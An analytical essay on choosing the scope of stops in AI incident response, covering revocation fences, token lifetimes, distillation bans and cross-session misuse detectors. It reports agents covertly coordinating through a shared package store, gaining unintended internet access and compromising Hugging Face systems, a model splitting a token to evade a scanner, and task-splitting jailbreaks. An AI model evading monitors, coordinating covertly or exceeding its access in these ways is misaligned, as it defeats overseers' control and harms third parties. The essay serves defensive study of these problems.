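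SoundGate works only if every action passes through it, which security researchers call complete mediation. If a developer forgets to connect one tool, actions through that tool bypass SoundGate. The connecting code is only 22 lines of Python, but Khan admits that the hard part is finding every tool in a large product that needs it. The operating system can help by blocking the tools' network connections to everything except SoundGate. A forgotten tool then fails with an error the first time someone uses it, instead of continuing to run unnoticed after a stop. Tools can also act through shared files or other programs on the same machine, so the operator has to restrict those routes separately.

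Tools must not act when they can't reach a gate like this, so an outage would halt consequential actions for every customer whose agents use it. Because SoundGate keeps separate records for each run, an operator can divide runs among several copies of the gate to limit how many customers one failure affects.

SoundGate also can't control work once it has let a tool hand that work to someone else. If it lets the travel agent put a job in another company's queue at noon, that company's worker can carry out the job at 6 p.m. without another check by SoundGate.

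### A worker shared by two customers

Zhu and Wang address this kind of handover with an example in which one remote worker serves two customers, A and B. A's task has placed a message in a queue and made a reservation with an outside provider. To stop A, the operator cancels the task and receives an acknowledgement, revokes the token that started the task, and sees the local process exit. Everything appears to have stopped, but the queue had already accepted the message, so the worker can still pick it up and turn the reservation into a firm booking.

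Killing the worker would prevent the booking, but B would lose a service that it is entitled to. Leaving the worker alone is also risky, because it could go on using A's authority while appearing to work for B. Zhu and Wang's solution has four parts:

1. **Retire A's authority.** A central ledger gives each customer's authority a version number. To stop A, the operator moves it from, say, version 7 to version 8. From then on nobody can issue or extend a permission under version 7.
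2. **Fence each endpoint.** Every system where an action can take effect, such as the hotel's booking system, starts to refuse version 7. These systems can't all do so at the same instant. If one of them accepts an action before its fence is up, the action stands, but the system must later produce a receipt for it.
3. **Account for messages in transit.** The sender may truthfully report that it has nothing left to send while the receiver truthfully reports that nothing has arrived, because a message is on its way between them. Each message therefore has its own ID, and each ID must match a record that the receiver accepted the message, a fence rejected it or it expired.
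4. **Re-authorise B's work.** Some of the worker's jobs may be running under A's authority although B's would be enough. The ledger switches such a job to B's current authority in a single step, without letting it do anything more than before. If a job needs both customers' permission, B's alone can't save it.

The following timeline, with invented details, shows how these parts interact. The worker is also checking prices for both customers, a job it happened to start under A's authority.

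| Time | Event | What happens to the work |
|---|---|---|
| 12:00:00 | The operator retires version 7 of A's authority | Nobody can issue new permissions under it |
| 12:00:01 | The worker pays a deposit for A | The payment goes through, because the payment system has no fence yet |
| 12:00:02 | The payment system puts up its fence | It refuses later payments under version 7 and issues a receipt for the deposit |
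| 12:00:03 | The ledger switches the price check to B's authority | The price check continues |
| 12:00:05 | The hotel's system puts up its fence | It refuses later bookings under version 7 |
| 18:00:00 | The queued job tries to confirm A's rooms | The hotel's system refuses |

Revoking A's token might not have stopped the 6 p.m. booking, because a system that has already accepted a job may not check the token again. The hotel's fence stops the booking because the hotel's system checks the version number when it makes the booking.

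### Three verdicts

The system then reports one of three results. "Quiescent" means that nothing can still take effect under A's old authority, though the worker may be busy with B's jobs. "Not quiescent" means there is evidence that something is still active, such as an unaccounted-for message. "Indeterminate" means that evidence is missing, perhaps because a provider is offline or cannot confirm that it put up a fence.

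Zhu and Wang never allow "indeterminate" to become "quiescent" just because time has passed or the operator has tried repeatedly. This is sensible, since a provider that doesn't respond may have finished the job or may be about to carry it out, and the operator can't tell which. However, the operator may never get a clear answer. Many outside services probably offer neither fences nor receipts of this kind, so "indeterminate" might well be the most common result at present.

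Zhu and Wang tested only 17 cases, all on their own software. They used a real worker process but no outside company, and the "actions" were harmless records. When they only cancelled the task, the late action went through in both cases. Retiring the authority without a fence didn't stop it either. When they retired the authority and added a fence, the system refused the late action in both cases. It also refused it after a restart and when a process tried to rely on out-of-date records. The worker had already scheduled the action in each of the main comparisons, so it is fairly clear that the fence made the difference.

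The software gave the expected result in all 17 cases. A separately written checker confirmed these results and rejected all 44 records that Zhu and Wang had deliberately falsified. The tests are good evidence that the software follows its own rules, but they don't show that a real hotel or payment company could or would implement those rules.

The mathematical proof that "quiescent" is never wrong assumes that the operator has a complete list of the systems A's work could reach, that every system on it enforces its fence and reports honestly, and that nobody has stolen the keys that sign the reports. This is Khan's condition again, but now it has to hold across several companies, most of which the operator doesn't control. The proof still holds if a provider goes offline, because the operator then gets no certificate rather than a false one.

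### How long authority survives

Most operators don't have fences at outside companies, so they have to revoke tokens or wait for them to expire. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (2026) estimates that when expiry is the only limit, the number of unauthorised operations is the agent's speed multiplied by the token's lifetime. An agent performing one operation a second can therefore perform 3,600 with a one-hour token. A person with the same token might manage a few dozen, so lifetimes that were acceptable for people can be far too long for agents.

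Microsoft Entra, the login system that many companies use for their staff and software, issues tokens that last an hour by default. As in GDP Labs' scheme, services normally accept such a token without checking with the issuer. A token that an attacker already holds can therefore keep working for up to 90 minutes after an administrator disables the user and revokes their session, according to *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID (Part 2 of 4)* (2026), a study by the security company ERNW.

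Microsoft's remedy is continuous access evaluation, in which Entra directly notifies the service to stop accepting a user's tokens. Microsoft aims for this to take effect almost immediately but warns that it may take up to 15 minutes. ERNW found that SharePoint and Teams usually began refusing tokens within 10 to 40 seconds, while Exchange, the email service, often took up to 5 minutes. These figures are rough because ERNW made only three measurements for each combination of service and event and checked every 10 seconds.

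The table shows what an agent could do in that time at one operation a second, which is an invented speed.

| What ends the authority | How long it can survive | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry, default token | 1 hour | 3,600 |
| Expiry, longest ordinary token | 90 minutes | 5,400 |
| Expiry, long-lived token | 28 hours | 100,800 |
| Revocation, Microsoft's upper figure | 15 minutes | 900 |
| Revocation, Exchange | Up to 5 minutes | Up to 300 |
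| Revocation, SharePoint and Teams | Usually 10 to 40 seconds | 10 to 40 |
| Fence | Until the endpoint puts it up | None after that |

Microsoft lets tokens with faster revocation last 28 hours, reasoning that a longer life is safe if Entra can cancel them at any time. This is true only where revocation works, and ERNW found signs of support in just 33 of the 740 Microsoft services it could check. Only 7 of those 33 issued the longer tokens. The program that requests a token chooses whether it gets the fast-revocation kind. A thief with a stolen refresh token, which is used to obtain new access tokens, may therefore be able to request an ordinary access token that Entra can't cancel.

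Fast revocation covers even fewer cases when software logs in as itself, as many agents do. According to Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation for workload identities*, it works only for requests to one service, Microsoft Graph, and developers have to opt in. For other services, switching off an application may only stop it from getting new tokens, according to Microsoft's *Deactivate an app registration*.

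A narrower stop can also be slower. To take away just one of a user's permissions, an administrator might remove the user from a group. Microsoft cautions that such a change can take up to a day to take effect, and advises revoking the user's whole session if the administrator can't wait that long. Reversing a mistake takes time too. If an administrator disables a user and then immediately restores the account, Exchange may not recognise it for another 35 to 40 minutes.

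GitHub, where many coding agents work, recently began letting administrators revoke one type of credential in an emergency, rather than all of a user's credentials at once (GitHub, *Credential revocation and deauthorization by token type*, 2026). But nobody can manually revoke the token that GitHub gives to an automated job, which lasts until the job finishes. GitHub suggests disabling automation for the whole repository during an incident so that no new tokens are issued. That would interrupt everyone else's automated jobs there, and GitHub doesn't say that disabling automation would cancel the suspicious job's token.

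Delegation makes revocation harder. With some credentials, an agent can make a weaker copy for a sub-agent without contacting the issuer, and the sub-agent can do the same for another. The issuer may not know that these copies exist. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* notes that the OpenID Foundation, which develops login standards, calls revocation across such chains "largely unsolved".

One partial solution is to make a sub-agent's authority depend on its parent. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) describes an existing scheme in which the parent agent must regularly prove that it is still running. If the proofs stop, the credentials of every agent below it expire after a limited time, so the operator doesn't need a list of sub-agents to stop them. However, a brief network failure could interrupt the proofs and end legitimate work. A worker shared by A and B would need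 a separate credential from B, or it would stop when A's agent did.

A company that controls its own tools can combine these methods. Fences are worth the effort for payments, emails, deletions and other actions that are hard to reverse. Short-lived tokens are probably enough for reading data, because a few extra minutes of access usually matter less, though they can do serious harm if the data is confidential.

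### Actions that have already happened

Even a perfect fence can't undo a completed action. Khan counts an action as complete once the tool can no longer take it back on its own, for example after it hands an email over for delivery. SoundGate can't recall a payment it has allowed, even if the bank hasn't replied. Zhu and Wang likewise count an action as complete if the endpoint accepted it before its fence went up. Their system also can't erase information an agent has already seen.

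Some actions have several stages, and a stop can fall between them. A card payment often starts with an authorisation, which sets the money aside, and ends with a capture, which collects it. If SoundGate allows the first and refuses the second, the customer's money stays set aside until someone releases it. An agent rebooking a flight might be stopped after it has cancelled the old ticket but before it has bought the new one, and the traveller would have been better off if the operator had waited a few seconds.

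Repairing the damage requires new actions, such as a refund or an email with a correction. The stopped session has lost its authority to act, so the operator needs a separate credential for the clean-up and a list of the actions that were completed. Zhu and Wang's receipts would provide part of that list. In the timeline above, they would show that the worker paid A's deposit one second after the stop, so someone could ask for the money back.

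## When does a narrow stop fail to contain the harm?

Harm may continue even after an operator aborts a session, fences off its queued jobs and revokes its credentials, because the harm did not depend on that session alone. The person responsible may return with another account, or may have spread the harm over many sessions that each look harmless. The fault may also lie in something that every session uses, such as the model itself.

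### The same actor returns

A ban blocks an account, so anyone who can open another account can get around it. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to distill Claude, which means training their own models on its answers. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies used proxy services that resell it. The accounts made more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, an average of roughly 670 each, which wouldn't look strange for a busy programmer.

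One proxy network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it.

Banning thousands of accounts at once didn't end a later campaign either. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) says that Alibaba reached Claude through two main pools of fraudulent accounts. When Anthropic banned the first pool, nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to the second. Anthropic counted more than 151 million exchanges between May and July, with a peak of almost 3 million a day. In an earlier letter, mentioned in Freifeld's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026), Anthropic had counted 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between April 22 and June 5.

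These are Anthropic's own figures about its competitors. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*, found the online reaction to the February allegations notably sceptical, mostly because Anthropic had itself been accused of taking other people's data. That complaint about hypocrisy gives no reason to doubt that the accounts existed.

To stop such a campaign, the provider has to find and block every account the same actor controls. Anthropic connected the February accounts through network addresses, request metadata, shared payment methods and coordinated timing, and in some cases other companies had seen the same actors. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* puts investigation and attribution before the ban. That order makes sense because banning accounts one at a time shows the actor which ones the provider has found, but it also lets the misuse continue during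 the investigation.

Linking accounts in this way can hurt innocent people, because students at one university may share a network address and relatives may share a payment card. Proxy services also use API keys stolen from legitimate customers. In those cases, the provider should revoke the stolen key and leave the customer's other access alone. According to Anthropic, Moonshot secretly forwarded almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude over ten days, using 5,380 fraudulent accounts. Those customers thought they were using Moonshot's model, so banning the accounts could have interrupted service for people who had never chosen Claude.

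### Linking accounts by what they ask

If an actor hides the payment and network clues, the provider can still see the prompts. In *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, Khilar (2026) tested how much prompts reveal, using real chatbot conversations and treating each network address as an account. Khilar replaced 50 ordinary accounts with colluding ones that sent about as many requests as the others. The monitor searched for groups of accounts whose topics departed from normal traffic in the same direction, and compared them with the most unusual groups from earlier weeks.

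On 17 weeks of data that Khilar had set aside, the monitor caught simple campaigns in 86% to 100% of weeks, with false alarms in about 2%. Monitors that judged each account separately caught almost nothing in earlier tests. This is strong evidence for looking at accounts together, but an alarm didn't identify every account the provider needed to ban. In the earlier tests, 94% to 100% of the accounts in a flagged group were colluding, but the group included only 12% to 31% of the campaign's accounts. In a campaign of 50 accounts, that is 6 to 16, so banning the flagged group would have left at least 34 active.

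The method was better at finding the rest of a campaign's accounts from a partial list than at finding the first ones. When Khilar supplied 30% of a campaign's accounts, which a provider might identify from payment records, the method used similarity between accounts to recover 96% to 100% of the campaign. The test favored the method, because the monitor was given the campaign's size and Khilar set its threshold using the test data.

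Ordinary customers can look exactly like distillers. Groups of 3 or 10 accounts that were only running a standard mathematics test on the model set off an alarm in 79% to 80% of weeks, about as often as distillation did. Khilar uses a simple bound to explain why better software can't fully solve this. Suppose that in a fraction π of weeks, some group of ordinary users behaves exactly as the campaign would. A monitor that may raise false alarms in at most a fraction α of weeks can then catch the campaign in at most a fraction α/π of weeks. If α is 1% and π is 10%, it catches the campaign in at most one week in ten. To do better, the provider must either accept more false alarms or find another difference between ordinary users and distillers.

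In each of Khilar's tests, colluders also made up 14% to 50% of the accounts. When they made up 2.5% or less, Khilar found no detector that was both sensitive and reliable. At a provider with 10 million accounts, a network of 20,000 would be only 0.2% of the total, so a large provider probably can't depend on prompts alone.

Verifying identity makes accounts harder to replace. Suppose, using invented figures, that a fraudulent account costs $1 without verification and $50 with it. Replacing 20,000 accounts would then cost $1 million instead of $20,000. Replacement would still be possible, because the proxy services already use false identities and stolen cards. Verification also makes honest users hand over documents, which the provider must protect, and shuts out people who don't have them.

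Anthropic has so far tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and startups, the routes that fraudsters exploited most. This is a reasonable compromise because most users keep their privacy, but fraudsters may move to routes with weaker checks.

### Harm that no single session shows

A user who never changes accounts can still defeat a per-session stop by dividing the work across sessions, because a single conversation may reveal little. In one of Anthropic's September cases, a China-based studio ran more than 20 dating apps and told customers that everyone on them was human. In two weeks of April 2026, Anthropic found over 4,700 AI personas that had talked to at least 25,000 people. The studio's instructions to Claude looked like those for an ordinary role-play product, and no exchange showed the deception or how the apps made money.

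Ending a few of these conversations would have left thousands of others running. Anthropic banned the accounts and organisations behind the apps, including throwaway ones held by the studio's employees. In a few sampled conversations, Claude identified the harm in its reasoning, for instance when a user disclosed a serious illness, but stayed in character. A monitor reading that reasoning might have found the operation sooner.

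Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, tested whether splitting up a harmful task helps the person who wants it done. They divided two tasks, a phishing kit and an incendiary device, into parts that looked harmless, then tried nine models in three ways over 1,080 runs. Asking for all the parts in one prompt succeeded in 18.7% of attempts. The success rate rose to 26% when they asked for the parts one after another in the same conversation, and to 37.4% when they gave each part to a fresh agent. An attempt counted as a success if it obtained at least half of the items on a checklist, so some successes were incomplete. Splitting the task made little difference to some models, including GPT-5.4.

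Their detector, also called Magnet, keeps a list for each user of the components that the model has already supplied. Experts first write down what each kind of attack requires. Suppose phishing requires a fake login page, an email template and hosting instructions. After each session, another model marks which of these the user received:

| Session | Login page | Email | Hosting | User's total |
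|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 of 3 |
| 2 (homework help) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 of 3 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 of 3 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 of 3 |

Components stay on the list once added, and the detector flags the user when the total reaches a threshold the provider sets. Harmless sessions don't change the total, so a user can't hide an attack by asking about other things in between.

Isak and Dressman compared Magnet with two other detectors on 336 scenarios. The last column below is calculated from their results, assuming that half the scenarios were attacks.

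| What the detector judges | Attacks caught | Flags that were correct | Harmless scenarios flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each session alone | 44.6% | 96.2% | About 1.8% |
| The user's 20 most suspicious messages | 72.0% | 94.5% | About 4.2% |
| The user's list of components (Magnet) | 75.0% | About 95.5% | About 3.6% |

Combining sessions caught many more attacks but seems to have roughly doubled the false alarms. That would be a serious problem on a real service, where attackers are rare. Suppose 100 of a million users are attackers. Magnet would flag 75 of them, along with about 36,000 innocent people. The real number of false alarms might be lower, because many of the harmless scenarios in the test were failed attacks, which are harder than ordinary conversations to tell apart from successful attacks. Even so, a flag should lead to a review rather than an automatic ban.

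Because the list never shrinks, a long-standing customer also has more time to accumulate entries that look incriminating together. A web developer may legitimately build a login page in March and write email templates in June. Removing old entries would help the developer, but also an attacker who waits between steps.

Giving one model every session to read doesn't solve the problem either. In *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents*, Azarafrooz (2026) compared a judge that read one session at a time with a judge that read the complete log. Both lost about half their ability to catch attacks on a harder set of scenarios, rewritten so that the harm appeared only across sessions. The model's input limit doesn't explain the failure, because the log was well within it. A third judge, which saw only the 50 most suspicious fragments, held up better. The test was small, with 54 scenarios in each set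 and one family of models.

*Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) describes a system that uses this kind of record to trigger a stop. The system keeps up to 30 of a user's most suspicious prompts and has a model judge the user from them. If the verdict is "harmful", it denies that user's later requests. The user is the right scope for this kind of harm if the user has only one account. Isak and Dressman make the same assumption, and they suggest that providers could try grouping activity by payment method, device or network address instead, but that would bring back the wrongful links described above.

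Keeping records across sessions has a privacy cost too, although Magnet's yes-or-no marks reveal much less than stored conversations.

### Faults that every session shares

The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 is an early example of a fault that no per-user stop could contain. The update, which finished rolling out to ChatGPT users on April 25, made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

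OpenAI widened its response in two steps, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Late on Sunday, April 27, it changed the model's standing instructions, which quickly reduced much of the sycophancy. On Monday it began restoring the previous version for everyone, which took about 24 hours. This stop covered the whole model but harmed few uninvolved users, because they got a working substitute. A provider that keeps the last good version ready can act on a shared fault much earlier.

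In the July 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, the agents shared several things, and OpenAI's first clean-up dealt with only one of them. OpenAI was testing the agents on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks, with some of its usual safeguards turned off to measure the models' full abilities. The agents were supposed to work separately, but they began leaving notes for each other in an internal store of software packages that all of them could reach. They also gained internet access that OpenAI had not intended.

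This was a research environment, and OpenAI reports no effect on customer data or on the functioning and availability of its products. Hugging Face was less fortunate, because agents compromised parts of its production systems between July 11 and 13. OpenAI's technical report on the incident gives dates for each step of the response:

| Date | What OpenAI did | What remained or came back |
|---|---|---|
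| June 27 | Investigated an alert; on-call staff advised that the test run did not have to stop | The agents kept using the store as a message board |
| July 5–6 | Took the store offline, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt it | The models and the test |
| July 7 | Resumed its cybersecurity tests | By July 8, agents had a new message board and internet access again |
| July 19–20 | Stopped the active ExploitGym runs, then blocked the test completely and removed the store from the agents' environment | Other work with the same family of models |
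| July 23–25 | Shut down the main model involved and its derivatives, and locked down the weights | One little-used version, which OpenAI found and shut down on July 29 |

The rebuild had cleared the first message board only as a side effect. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that an internal team had seen message-board activity in late May, but the leaders handling the July 5 incident did not know how significant it was. They repaired what looked like compromised software, which was a sensible response to the fault they knew about.

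Part of the fault was probably in the model. OpenAI later found that serious cases of unauthorised communication had become more common during one of the training runs that produced it. If the model had learned to look for ways to contact other agents, cleaning the store couldn't remove that habit. The test also played a part, because it gave agents that were stuck a reason to look for help. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and these accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

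By then, OpenAI would have achieved very little by stopping a single run, because other agents could still have read its notes. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used the unsanctioned channel between July 7 and 13. A per-session kill switch depends on sessions being separate, and the channel had linked these.

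Stopping the main model on July 5 would probably have prevented much of the damage, since that model drove most of the activity. But agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and on July 19, agents running yet another internal model used material that earlier agents had left in the store to regain administrator access. OpenAI therefore had to both stop the model and clean up the store, because the problem could have returned if it had done only one.

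The little-used version found on July 29 shows a more ordinary problem. A company can shut down a model completely only if it knows where all the copies and derivatives are.

We can't infer from the incident how often customers' agents would behave like this. OpenAI found that the tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than 100-fold when it ran the test with ChatGPT's production software and standing instructions. But a shared component could also connect sessions in a customer-facing service, even if the agents weren't looking for it.

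### Signs that a stop should be wider

Nobody knows at the start of an incident whether stopping one session will be enough, but new observations can change the odds quickly. Suppose, with invented figures, that a provider initially estimates a 1% chance that a fault is shared across sessions. The same odd behaviour then appears in an unrelated customer's session, and this is 50 times as likely to happen if the fault is shared as if it is not. The odds rise from 1:99 to 50:99, a probability of about 34%. Under the assumptions of the earlier worked example, that is high enough to justify stopping the whole service.

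These are the signs that the cases above suggest watching for:

| What the provider sees | What it suggests | Wider stop to consider |
|---|---|---|
| Similar requests resume from other accounts soon after a ban | The actor has spare accounts | All accounts linked to the actor |
| One user's sessions each produce a different part of something harmful | The user is splitting up the task | The user |
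| Many conversations look harmless, but the product built on them deceives people | The operator is responsible | The organisation |
| Unconnected users report the same bad behaviour | The fault is in the model or the platform | The feature or the model |
| A supposedly isolated run knows something that only another run had found | The runs share a hidden channel | Every run that can reach the channel |
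| The problem returns after a clean-up | The clean-up missed part of the cause | Whatever the clean-up left running, such as the model |

Most of these signs can have innocent explanations. A company that tests a model from ten accounts produces coordinated traffic, and two users may report the same behaviour because they copied the same prompt. A provider can therefore make the wider stop temporary while someone checks the cause.

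OpenAI is developing triggers of this kind for its own research. They cover attempts to get past a boundary, unauthorised coordination between agents or runs, and circumvention of another company's security controls. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI expects responders to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

A quiet period after a stop is weak evidence that it worked. The agents' contact returned on July 8, but OpenAI did not detect suspicious activity again until July 19, after the intrusion at Hugging Face was over. Before resuming work, a provider should check that its monitors would catch the same problem in a different form.

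## How does the choice of scope change incident response?

Responders usually have to choose a scope before they know the cause. Suppose a monitor at the travel company reports that a booking agent is reading strangers' travel records. To stop the whole assistant, staff only need to know that something is wrong and where the switch is. To stop only that agent, they also need to know its session and have a switch that works on one session.

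| Step | What a full stop needs | What a narrow stop needs as well |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | A sign that something is wrong | An alert that includes the session's ID |
| Attribute | Nothing at first | Logs that connect the action to a session and the session to a user |
| Choose a scope | Someone allowed to shut down the service | Some reason to think the fault is local, and someone on duty who may stop one customer |
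| Preserve evidence | Copies of the shared logs and systems | A copy of the stopped session before anyone cleans up |
| Widen or narrow | A way to show that part of the service is safe | Close monitoring of the sessions still running |
| Restore | A repaired service | A way to lift one block without lifting the others |

### Finding the session responsible

Staff can trace an action to a session only if the logs already connect the two. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre, a government agency, advises organisations to record each user's account ID, role and login method, along with session or correlation IDs. A correlation ID is a label that each system copies into its own log, so that investigators can follow one request from the chat app to the database. Without one, the travel company might know that an agent read the records at 2:10 p.m. while 40 sessions were active, but not which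 session the agent was acting in.

Logs organised by session also help with detection, because some misbehaviour is visible only across several steps. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem. A scanner blocked the attempt because it contained an authentication token. The model then split the token into two disguised fragments and rejoined them while its program was running, so the scanner never saw a complete token. In response, OpenAI built a monitor that reviews whole sessions. Each alert from such a monitor is already tied to a session, so it can go straight to a per-session switch.

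Responders can also make the opposite mistake and attribute a shared fault to one customer. In an outage from the GPT-4 era, OpenAI lost most of a cache that it used to check customers' credentials, and at the peak 70% of GPT-4 API requests failed. Because the cache was organised by user, some customers saw every request fail while others saw few or no failures. An engineer looking at one badly affected customer could easily have blamed that customer's account. Checking a few unrelated customers before deciding that a fault is local can help prevent this mistake.

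Responders are more likely to stop the whole system when they can't trace an incident to its source. Japan's AI safety institute (Japan AISI) argues that established incident-response frameworks don't adequately deal with AI systems when nobody can observe why they act. It says an organisation that can't tell how far an incident reaches may resort to "excessive system-wide suspension". The institute therefore proposes judging AI systems partly by how well staff can observe and contain them.

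The best-known of those frameworks comes from the US standards agency NIST, which revised it in April 2025 to make incident response part of an organisation's wider management of cybersecurity risk (NIST, 2025). In November, the Coalition for Secure AI released its first framework for responding to AI incidents, according to OASIS Open's *Coalition for Secure AI Releases Two Actionable Frameworks for AI Model Signing* (2025).

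### Who gives the order?

Microsoft advises putting one person in command of an AI incident. This person doesn't need to be the deepest technical expert, but everyone has to know who can decide. It also advises responders to contain the harm before they finish investigating, such as by disabling a feature, adding a content filter or throttling access while they work out how far the harm extends. In scope, all three measures fall between stopping one session and shutting down the service.

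A narrow switch loses much of its advantage if every use needs an executive's approval. The provider could let the engineer on duty stop any session or suspend any user for an hour, since a mistake would do little harm. Stopping a feature or a tenant might need a duty manager's approval, and stopping a model might need an executive's. The manager and the executive need deputies, because if the executive is asleep and no one else can stop the model, the engineer can only keep stopping sessions one at a time.

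Junior staff also have to feel free to raise an alarm, which Microsoft lists among its principles.

Whoever orders the stop should also say what to save. Responders need to copy what the stopped session leaves behind before anyone repairs the system, and they may also need records from shared systems. A full restart can destroy evidence from every session. Microsoft recommends investigating while containment is under way, which lets investigators ask for a copy before engineers clear something.

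Experts estimate that OpenAI spent $4 million to $15 million on computing alone to investigate the Hugging Face incident, according to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026). A provider won't spend that much on every suspicious session, so most per-user and per-session stops will end with the cause only partly understood.

### Start narrow or start wide?

The earlier expected-loss example compared switches at a single moment. In a real response, the team can change the scope as it learns more. The default scope therefore matters mainly because of how long a wrong first choice stays in place.

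Let *p* be the chance that the fault is shared. A shared fault causes a loss of *h* per hour until someone contains it, and a full stop causes a loss of *c* per hour. The team needs *n* hours to discover that a fault is shared if it starts narrow, and *w* hours to establish that a fault is local if it starts wide. Starting narrow then adds an expected loss of *p* × *h* × *n*, while starting wide adds (1 − *p*) × *c* × *w*. The team should start wide when *p* × *h* × *n* is larger.

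The thresholds below use the earlier invented costs of $50 million an hour for an uncontained shared fault and $2 million an hour for a full stop.

| Hours to discover a shared fault after starting narrow | Hours to establish a local fault after starting wide | Start wide if the chance of a shared fault is above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3.8% |
| 10 | 1 | 0.4% |
| 1 | 10 | 28.6% |

A narrow stop tends to make mistakes harder to notice, because it also ends the stopped session's alerts. Starting narrow is therefore reasonable only if the team's monitoring is good enough to catch a mistake quickly. Stopping the whole service is much easier to notice, but it also removes the live behaviour that staff would like to study, so they may have to recreate the problem in a test environment.

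A provider can use different defaults for different functions. Starting narrow seems right for ordinary chat, where most harm is limited and users can report it. For a new tool that moves money or deletes data, starting wide is safer, at least until the provider has seen a few incidents and knows how long they take to diagnose. Either way, the plan should set a time to reconsider the scope, because a team busy with repairs may otherwise leave the first choice in place.

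### When customers' data gets mixed up

Starting narrow makes little sense when the software that separates customers has itself failed. This happened to ChatGPT on March 20, 2023, when some users saw the titles of other people's conversations. OpenAI traced the fault to an open-source library that connected its servers to Redis, a fast temporary store for user information. Many requests shared a pool of connections to this store, and a cancelled request could leave its answer behind:

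1. The server asks the store for Ana's details over one of the shared connections.
2. Something cancels the request before the server has collected the answer.
3. The connection goes back into the pool with Ana's details still waiting in it.
4. The server uses the same connection to ask for Ben's details and receives Ana's.

Usually the answer was the wrong type of data, and Ben got an error. Sometimes the type matched, and the server treated Ana's details as his. The bug became serious at 1 a.m. Pacific time, when OpenAI accidentally introduced a change that caused a spike in cancelled requests.

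OpenAI took all of ChatGPT offline. It later found that other users might have been able to see payment-related information for 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers active during a nine-hour window. This included names, email and payment addresses, and the last four digits of card numbers. OpenAI believes very few people's data was actually revealed, because another user would have had to open a misdirected email or visit the subscription page at the wrong moment.

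No user had done anything wrong, so there was nobody to block. A block might also have been unreliable, because if the server had looked up blocked users in the same store, it could have received the answer for someone else. Stopping sessions might have made things worse if it cancelled requests to the store, because that could have left more answers behind.

OpenAI sensibly began by shutting down all of ChatGPT rather than only the chat history and subscription pages, where the known leaks appeared. The faulty connections also carried user information for other purposes, and nobody could be sure at first that the leaks were limited to those two pages. OpenAI then narrowed the shutdown by restoring ChatGPT first and chat history later, with a few hours of history missing.

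Asana, which makes project-management software, had a similar problem in 2025 but could use a narrower stop. On May 1 it released a server that let AI tools such as ChatGPT read and change a customer's projects through MCP, the protocol that connects agents to tools. The server had a bug that could show one organisation's data to users at another. In an email to customers quoted by the security company UpGuard (2025), Asana said it took the server down as soon as it discovered the bug on June 4. By then the bug had apparently been there for about five weeks.

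Asana said the bug affected roughly 1,000 customers, according to TechRadar's *Asana admits one of its AI features might have exposed your data*. That is under 1% of its more than 130,000 paying customers. There was no sign that attackers had used the bug or that anyone had looked at another organisation's data.

The fault was in the connector, so Asana could switch that off for everyone and leave its main product running. Blocking individual organisations wouldn't have helped, because any connected organisation could have received someone else's data. The connector stayed off until June 17, which would have been a very long time to shut down all of Asana.

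The two cases suggest that when responders can no longer trust the separation between users, they should close the smallest part of the service whose boundary they still trust. For Asana, that was the connector. For OpenAI, it was probably ChatGPT itself, at least for the first few hours, because the company had found a fault in something that much of ChatGPT relied on.

Asana says its customers' administrators can now separately block each AI application that uses the newer connector, whereas the beta had one block for all of them. Asana also keeps the connector's tokens separate from those for its ordinary API, so that a stolen token does less damage. These controls would help with one compromised application, but not with another bug in the connector's access checks.

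### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, August 18, 2026) describes a rule for the company's own training and evaluation runs that limits how long staff can remain undecided. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass possible problems to automated investigators, which review the agent's tool use, its available reasoning and the full sequence of events. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity.

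If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams, and the 30-minute deadline mentioned earlier begins. OpenAI expects the teams to pause the activity unless they conclusively establish that the alert is false.

Under this rule, nobody has to prove that the danger is real before stopping a run. This is much better than what happened in the weeks before the Hugging Face incident, when on-call staff let the test run continue. But the pause isn't automatic, and the two half-hours could add up to an hour between the first sign and the pause. A fast agent can do a lot in that time.

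The rule came with a large monitoring programme. OpenAI requires monitoring for all reinforcement-learning training and evaluations that use tools, if the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. In August it extended the requirement to all other use of Astra with tools. It estimates that monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored, but this varies widely by workload.

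The rule suits research because OpenAI mostly loses its own time and computing power during a pause. Whether it would also suit a public service with customers depends on what staff have to pause.

Thirty minutes is too long when responders only have to pause one session. Pausing a session disrupts so little that the system can do it first and a person can check afterwards. OpenAI's monitor for long-running sessions already works roughly this way.

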